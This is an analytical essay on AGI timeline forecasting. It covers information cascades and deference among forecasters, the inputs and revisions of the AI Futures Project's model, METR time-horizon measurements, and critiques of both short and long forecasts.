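Suppose a new medical treatment has a 50% chance of working, and doctors decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier doctors chose, but not those doctors' clues.

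1. Ann's clue is favorable, so she adopts the treatment. Everyone can infer what her clue was.
2. Bob adopts it too if his clue is favorable. If his clue is unfavorable, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that both adopted. Ann's clue was favorable, and Bob's probably was. Even if Carol's own clue is unfavorable, the treatment has a 57% chance of working, so she adopts it either way.
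4. Dan knows that Carol would have adopted the treatment whatever her clue, so her choice tells him nothing. He faces the same decision that she did, and so does everyone after him.

From Carol onward, the doctors are in an information cascade. With these numbers, Ann and Bob make the same choice 79% of the time, so a cascade usually starts at once. The eventual cascade is correct about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% each doctor could have managed alone. If 59 doctors had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99% of the time.

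A respected first mover makes a cascade worse. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is slightly more reliable than the others, Bob copies her even when his own clue points the other way, and the whole profession acts on one clue. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. Because cascades rest on so little information, a single new public clue can end one.

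### How well the model fits AGI forecasts

Some features of the timelines debate match the model. Prominent forecasters publish their median dates, newcomers often hear those dates before studying the question, and few people produce original analyses. A forecaster with a reputation for thorough work could easily have Ann's role.

But forecasters give dates and probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no. If the doctors had to state probabilities, Carol would say 93% after a third favorable clue and 70% after an unfavorable one, so Dan could tell which she had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't usually form when people can adjust their choices slightly to reflect their own information. Members of the community also publish their reasons, so readers can check them for mistakes.

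The model fits better when people face a coarse choice, such as whether to leave a job for AI safety. Vague answers can also hide information. In one of the review's examples, people can choose "no," "yes" or a midpoint, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If clues are right 70% of the time, the first person does best to choose the midpoint whatever their clue, so others learn nothing from the choice. An AGI forecaster who says "sometime in the 2030s" to be safe may be just as uninformative.

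Precise forecasts can also lose information, though less completely. Da and Huang's *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* studied Estimize, a website where analysts, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. The more public information users looked at before forecasting, the less weight they put on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's consensus became less accurate because it left out things that only some of them knew. WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

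Metaculus users can also see the community's AGI forecast, and moving toward it may benefit each user but make the median less informative. Estimize users find out every quarter who was right, but AGI forecasters get no such feedback on the date itself, so they have less evidence for deciding whom to follow.

### Whom members said they followed

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra was an Open Philanthropy researcher whose 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. Her median date at the time was 2050.

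The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Respondents named each roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Clarke also gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

The six leading answers represented about three lines of thought. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a third. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular names themselves deferred to these clusters, which would mean more deference than the answers showed.

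The survey has serious limits. Anyone could take it, and Clarke says the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who acts on AI timelines. It recorded how people ranked their choices but not how much weight they gave each. People on these forums also gain status by having their own view, so respondents may have been too quick to claim one, even to themselves.

The line between deferring and forming one's own view is also vague. Members generally use "deference" to mean taking account of what someone believes, and how trustworthy they are, without examining the arguments. Someone who spent an afternoon reading Cotra's report and found it convincing could reasonably have answered either "my own view" or "Cotra."

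Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since 2025, but a few members have said whom they follow. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines, and he worked on *AI 2027* himself. In *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, a member who had been deferring to others asks how likely they are to form a better view than Kokotajlo or Cotra.

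The post rejects blind deference, partly because there is no neutral way to choose an expert. Deferring to superforecasters rather than the heads of AI companies means giving more weight to track records than to inside information. These two posts suggest that Kokotajlo and his colleagues have become more influential since 2022, but two posts are too few to establish it.

### One opinion that sounds like many

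Clarke had announced the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which argues that deference does the most harm when people don't mention it. Members often say "median 2040" without explaining how they arrived at it. Someone who hears 2040 from five friends may count five independent opinions, even if four of the friends got the date from the fifth. Clarke worries that people then become too confident, and that those who talk to each other most settle on similar dates for no good reason.

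One commenter recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to gain a certain ability. Asked why they thought so, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who were themselves repeating what they had heard from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and the ability arrived about a year later. Deference had spread a good forecast, but it had also made one person's opinion look like the independent judgment of more than a dozen.

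Clarke proposes that people say where their dates come from, for example that they defer to Cotra, or that they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into her model and haven't decided whether they accept its assumptions. Listeners could then discount dates that repeat someone else's, though they might miss some. Another commenter pointed out that a person who hears technical reasons for an early date may think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. They may also never hear the counterarguments, because the speaker didn't know them or left them out.

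### Copying a date and sharing a model

Two forecasters can also give similar dates because they use the same data or the same model, which correlates their errors just as copying would. But other people can inspect a model and change its inputs to see how the date changes, which they can't do with a copied date.

Cotra's model starts from a probability distribution over the computing power needed to train transformative AI with the ideas available in 2020. It then estimates how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much developers will spend on it and how much new ideas reduce the requirement. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo identified the starting distribution as his main disagreement with Cotra. She put about a 50% chance on 10³⁵ calculations being enough, roughly a trillion times the number used to train the largest models of the time. Kokotajlo calculated that raising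 this chance to 80% would make her median about ten years earlier, around 2040.

Forecasters who used Cotra's model but doubted one of its numbers could see how much that number mattered. They could not have joined the argument about it if they had only copied her estimate of 2050. Many forecasters now rely on METR's measurements and could all be misled if METR's tasks are unlike real jobs, but here too critics can check the source, by testing how well the tasks match those jobs.

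Forecasters who share a model can still expect different dates. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo work on the same project, but Lifland expects AGI later. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms top human experts was a year and a half earlier than their model's, because he thought the model left out some of the ways AI would speed up its own development.

### Whether deference makes dates earlier or later

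Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades are one of the main reasons people's timelines are as long as they are, at least within the community, whereas worries about deference usually concern early dates. He distinguishes a person's "inside view," which comes from their own reasoning, from their all-things-considered view, which also accounts for what other people think.

His evidence includes an informal poll in the 2021 post. He asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate the probability that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. He later reported that people's inside views implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views. His own answers were 99% on his inside view and 90% overall.

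Kokotajlo calls the poll weak evidence. The question was about computing power rather than dates, and the respondents had just read his descriptions of five ways to build powerful AI with the amount in question. He was surprised that almost everyone agreed with him, but he later talked to several people whose answers were below 80%. His own adjustment is also weak evidence of deference, because an estimate that starts at 99% has little room to move except down. He was adjusting for unknown unknowns as well as other people's judgment, so it's unclear how much of the change came from deference.

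Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reports a smaller effect in the same direction. To avoid starting cascades, he usually states probabilities close to the ones he held before deferring to anyone. Deferring makes his median somewhat later but also raises his probability for very early dates. If many members do the same, their published dates are more independent than their private ones, and probably a little earlier. A poll that doesn't ask separately for members' views before and after deferring will mix the two.

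Some people with short timelines may also have kept quiet about them. In a discussion of Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly because they feared persuading others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. Members who relied on public statements at the time would have seen later dates than some insiders privately believed.

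Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists promoted overly long timelines at the expense of better ones. Replies dispute part of this. One says that many Open Philanthropy staff had median timelines under 30 years and directed much of their AI safety funding at short-timeline scenarios. Another points out that some of the most prominent recent forecasts, including *AI 2027*, have been very early. In 2018, deferring to the best-known figures would therefore have made many people's predicted dates later, but now it could make them earlier.

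The direction depends on whom members follow. Suppose three members' own estimates are 5, 10 and 15 years, and each gives half the weight to someone else's estimate.

| Whom the members follow | Estimates after deferring | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5, 10 and 15 years | 10 years |
| The three members' own average | 7.5, 10 and 12.5 years | 10 years |
| An analyst who says 4 years | 4.5, 7 and 9.5 years | 7 years |
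| Outside experts who say 24 years | 14.5, 17 and 19.5 years | 17 years |

When members defer, the spread of their dates halves in every case, but the average date becomes later only if they defer to someone whose date is later than their own.

Some members give weight to views from outside the community. Alexander leaves some probability for dates after 2045 because smart people outside the community consider them possible, and he prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons." But members seem to give outsiders little weight overall. A commenter on the 2022 survey results was surprised that so few respondents deferred to AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, but approved because many answers in those surveys were inconsistent. Another commenter complained that the community ignored whole fields, such as cognitive science and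 the history of technology, and might even treat a skeptic's doubts as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

The evidence therefore modestly supports Kokotajlo's view about prominent forecasters with early dates of their own. Nobody has published dates from before and after deferring for the members who mostly rely on such forecasters, and people who follow the AI Futures Project could easily have moved earlier. If Kokotajlo is right about the community as a whole, deference can't explain why its dates are earlier than LEAP's, because the gap would be wider without it. Deference would still make the members' agreement look more impressive than it is, because their dates would be closer together than their own reasoning had put them.

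## Which parts of a short forecast come from data and which from judgement

Community members who defer to the AI Futures Project are relying on a forecast that anyone can test, because the group publishes its model online and lets readers change the inputs and see how the dates shift. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states that only some inputs have an empirical basis and calls the rest "intuitive guesses." A shared prior could affect the forecast through those guesses much more easily than through the measurements.

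### From METR's tests to automated research

The model starts from METR's time horizons, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks against the clock, and then gives AI models the same tasks. For each AI model it fits a curve:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

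Here *p* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, which is t = 2^(α/β).

A horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long the AI takes, since the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

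The second ingredient is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A better training method therefore raises it just as more computing power would. The forecasters choose a horizon at which coding would count as automated and estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to reach it. The model then projects a leading company's chips, its staff and the help the staff get from AI until the company has that much effective compute. At that point, the company has an Automated Coder, an AI it would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

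Two more stages follow. A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, at the level of the best human. After that, the model runs on to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the closest thing in it to AGI, and then to superintelligence. The pace of these stages depends partly on whether improvements in taste speed up further improvements. If taste alone were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take *b* times as long as the one before:

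b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The faster new ideas get harder to find, the lower *r* is. In the model behind *AI 2027*, *r* was between 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling was faster than the last. In the newer model, the median inputs give an *r* of about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, though doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. No AI had a top researcher's taste when the group chose these values, so nobody could measure *r* at the stage where it matters most.

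| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing AI models | Measured, though experts estimated some task lengths |
| Current doubling time | Measured, but sensitive to the period chosen |
| Future computing power and staff | Extrapolated, with judgments about when growth will slow |
| Whether later doublings get easier | Judged |
| Horizon that counts as automated coding | Judged |
| How much AI now speeds up coding | Partly measured, with widely varying results |
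| How quickly research taste improves | Extrapolated from AI's past progress on other skills |
| Link between AI research and all other cognitive work | Judged, very roughly |
| Adjustment for whatever the model omits | Judged |

The last adjustment can be large. In December 2025 the model gave Eli Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data.

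The measured inputs have weaknesses too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It notes that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate of their length instead. It also finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

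The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons currently grow by that factor in only about four months. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

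Long tasks are also scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours at 50% success, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, the wait for a horizon of *H* hours is:

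months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months, which gives a slower alternative.

| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

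The dates run from September 2027 to spring 2034, and all start from the same measured horizon. Moving the threshold from a month to a century adds about three years at the faster pace. The AI Futures Project uses the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter, so its thresholds are further away than they appear in the table.

Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. By April 2026 he had cut his median estimate of the threshold from three years to one because of the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With the four-month doubling time he estimated in the same update, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. Opus 4.6 was evidence about AI, but no measurement connects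 how impressive a model seems with the horizon at which companies could do without programmers.

The trend also has to last. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. METR's data start with models from 2019, so by this rule the long-run trend should last until about 2034. The faster pace began in 2024 and should last until about 2029, which is long enough for time horizons to reach a working year but not a century.

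*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute and could no longer expand so quickly. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in December and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's November figures don't show one yet.

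### If no horizon is long enough

Perhaps no time horizon, however long, would amount to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds even to an Automated Coder. A horizon is most naturally read as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. On that reading, an AI with a horizon of a century would still do worse than people on longer projects, and exponential growth in the horizon would never produce an AI that beats people at every length.

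Kokotajlo thinks such an AI will eventually exist, so he expects the doublings to get faster until the horizon becomes infinite. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total wait is then:

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so the wait would be 36 months whether today's AI could manage 27-hour tasks or only 27-second ones. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the wait would be 72 months, and if the doublings never got faster, it would be endless.

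The full model is also very sensitive to this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, finds that changing how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When an Effective Altruism Forum user set this parameter so that horizons grew exponentially with effective compute, the date was 2042. With Kokotajlo's other inputs from December 2025, a pure exponential gave 2034, five years later than his preferred curve. A doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030.

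METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Kokotajlo's argument implies that the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, but not when. Forecasters can place this change in 2028 or decades later, depending on when they already expect AGI, and fit the same measurements equally well, so a prior can have more influence on this date than on any other part of the model.

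Even an AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks might fall short of AGI, because the tasks are self-contained software problems with answers a computer can check. In that case, the trend gives a date for automated coding at most. It would still be some evidence about AGI, since fast progress in software is more likely if AGI is near than if it is far. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely one thinks coding is linked to the rest of human work.

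### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland and his colleagues added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. They did this because the threshold on the horizon scale was very uncertain and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upward.

Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20:

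months = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months, so the threshold matters much less than it does with time horizons.

The current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder arrives in September 2027 if the uplift is 4, and in about May 2030 if it is 1.04. The Anthropic surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

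Better measurements are possible. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either helps over working without AI, but repeating it with each new model would produce a trend.

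The best evidence about the later stages comes from inside one company, Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount when it reached that stage a year earlier, in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. If that explanation is right, the acceleration is real but is weak evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

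The other new method extrapolates revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and the total was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It argues that AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything, but this assumes much of what the forecast is meant to establish.

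All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues call a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast is robust. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because each method sets only the effective compute that automated coding requires, the rest of the model stays the same, and the same three people chose the inputs.

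Kwa's model is a more independent check, because it leaves out time horizons and uses 8 parameters instead of 33. It tracks *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so automating half the tasks doubles the pace and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The median date for 99% is late 2032. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. People who expect AGI in 2050 may think a stall is likely.

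### The charge that short timelines lack evidence

A 2026 forum post criticizes short timelines for resting on narratives and ad hoc models, and uses *AI 2027* as its main example of both. It argues that a story can make a chain of events feel inevitable without giving any reason to believe it. It compares ad hoc models to city politicians' cost forecasts for a new railway, in which supporters and opponents adjust the assumptions until they get the result they want. Because ordinary readers can't easily find the faults in such models, the post recommends strong skepticism toward any predictive model without academic consensus behind it.

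The AI Futures Project replies that a forecaster without a model makes the same guesses privately, where nobody can correct them. It also thinks extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was less than five years away, but when the model gave a later date, he mostly went with the model.

The history of the group's own models partly supports both sides. The *AI 2027* model ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug in its estimate of how much AI would help before coding was automated. With median inputs, the replacement model predicted a fully automated coder almost five years later. Smaller speed-ups from partial automation accounted for about two of those years, and slower growth in computing power and staff for another. The group says that better modeling changed its views more than new evidence did.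 Mistakes therefore contributed a good deal to an early and influential date, but the group could find and correct them because the model was explicit.

Horizons have grown quickly for years, and two critical reanalyses did not overturn that finding, so the post goes too far in charging that there is no evidence. It is more convincing about the inputs set by judgment, which can move the date by decades. Some judgment also comes before the model. Kokotajlo thinks a model this detailed is appropriate only for someone who has already considered simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all. He had done so and concluded that AGI could well arrive within a decade. A skeptic who disagrees with him on those questions has little reason to argue about the model's parameters.

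Other critics focus on the gap between benchmarks and jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR itself warns against this reading. Its tasks resemble work a new hire could do without background knowledge, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no computer can score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

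AI time horizons may be much shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag the extrapolations by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. Critics have replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend.

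METR has begun testing work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

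Kokotajlo accepts that some untested skills matter. He finds it especially plausible that AI models are limited because they don't keep learning on the job as people do and need far more data. He replies that AI may be able to automate AI research without overcoming either limitation, and that automated research would then quickly overcome both. No measurement yet supports the second claim.

The model also leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Its milestone for AI that matches top experts requires only that the AI *could* automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong objection to treating the milestone's predicted date as a forecast of mass unemployment, but a weak objection to treating it as a forecast of AI's abilities.

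### What supports a forecast of 2050

Most long forecasts are harder to separate into data and judgement because they come from surveys, where respondents can answer "2050" without showing any inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is an exception. Her median of 2050 rested partly on data, but she had to judge how much computing power would be required by comparison with the human brain.

With newer data, this approach gives earlier dates. Tom Davidson's later model estimated the requirement in the same way and predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the updated model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group has a stake in that conclusion, but another brain-based model, from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

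The measurements that best support 2050 show AI falling short at real work. They include Naam's figures, METR's judgment tasks, and a test of six leading AI models on Epoch AI's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The slow spread of electricity through American factories supports late dates for economic effects, though not for capabilities.

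People with short timelines also agree that AI can't yet do most jobs. To get from that shortfall to a forecast of 2050, a forecaster needs a view about how quickly it will close. Suppose the forecaster accepts METR's measure and thinks AGI requires a horizon of a century of work. Reaching that horizon in mid-2050 would take 12.9 doublings over about 282 months, or one every 22 months. That is six times slower than the current pace and three times slower than METR's original estimate.

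A shortage of chips or money could slow progress that much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of horizons as proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Under that model, growth in computing power would have to average about a sixth of its present rate for the next two decades. That is possible, but it is a forecast about investment and chip production that few survey respondents can have worked out.

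A forecaster can instead hold that time horizons on tidy tasks reveal little about whole jobs. This is a reasonable reading of the tests on real work, but it leaves a forecast of 2050 without a supporting trend, because almost nobody has measured AI's progress on such work for more than a few months. If researchers repeated Epoch's and METR's tests every quarter to the same standards, people with long timelines would have their own growth rate to extrapolate.

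## How the groups respond to new evidence and to each other

Even when forecasters can't fully explain how they arrived at a date, others can watch how it changes. A date based on evidence should move when AI progresses faster or slower than the forecaster expected, while one based on a starting assumption should hardly move, or should follow the opinions of the forecaster's friends.

### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

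A forecaster who reasons well can't know which way the next piece of evidence will push, because anything predictable already belongs in today's forecast. For an event *A* and a piece of evidence *E* that hasn't arrived yet:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and a major test of AI is due next year. They think there is a 40% chance of a strong result, which would raise their forecast to 45%. A weak result must then lower it to 20%, since 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If they instead find that either result would leave them above 30%, they should raise the forecast now.

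The rule applies to the probability-weighted average move, so a forecast can move in one direction more often than the other. Someone who always sees a 5% chance of AGI in the coming year has a median about 13.5 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still about 13.5 years away, so the forecast date is a year later. This forecaster is right to be 95% sure of moving to a later date, because the other 5% is the chance that AGI arrives. Small moves toward later dates can therefore come from the passage of time alone, but repeated moves toward earlier dates require repeated surprises.

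### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025, 2028 from February, and the end of 2029 by August. The AI Futures Project also corrected mistakes in its model that year, so new evidence explains only part of its move toward later dates. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their medians for the Automated Coder back toward earlier dates.

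| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They had also lowered their estimates of the doubling time because of new METR data, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than they did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so, as the formula above requires, some researchers' expectation of one must count slightly in its favor.

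In August, Lifland and colleagues described their dates as little changed, although both medians had moved earlier by more than five months. Part of the shift may reflect a change in the question. They had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and they decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. They also acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

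METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate led to a much larger revision on November 10. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. He had also given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

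One of their methods applied Bayes' rule directly. They left the model's inputs unchanged and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering simulations this way works well if the model is basically right, but a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. If METR's figure had a 40% chance under a rival model, the result would favor the rival by at least ten to one. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

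The group's dates have moved both earlier and later, for reasons that outsiders can mostly check, so a fixed prior can't fully explain them. Three consecutive moves toward earlier dates are weak evidence of bias, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

A more serious criticism is that the November revision was predictable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace of development, so many people who revised their dates after METR's report should have done so months earlier. But AI companies benefit when people believe they are progressing quickly, so an outside investigation was stronger evidence than their own statements. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

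### Common news or common mood

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, made one of the forecasts itself. Metaculus made another, and the rest come from individuals such as Kokotajlo, Lifland, Ajeya Cotra and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

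Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

Forecasters who study the same AI models and the same METR results should often revise their timelines in the same direction, but some have given different reasons for their revisions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained that he had lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated by 2028 because unusually fast progress in 2025, which he had thought quite plausible, didn't happen. In 2026 he updated toward shorter timelines. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy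 to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. Kokotajlo's reasons in spring 2026 were mainly METR's doubling times and the quality of one new model.

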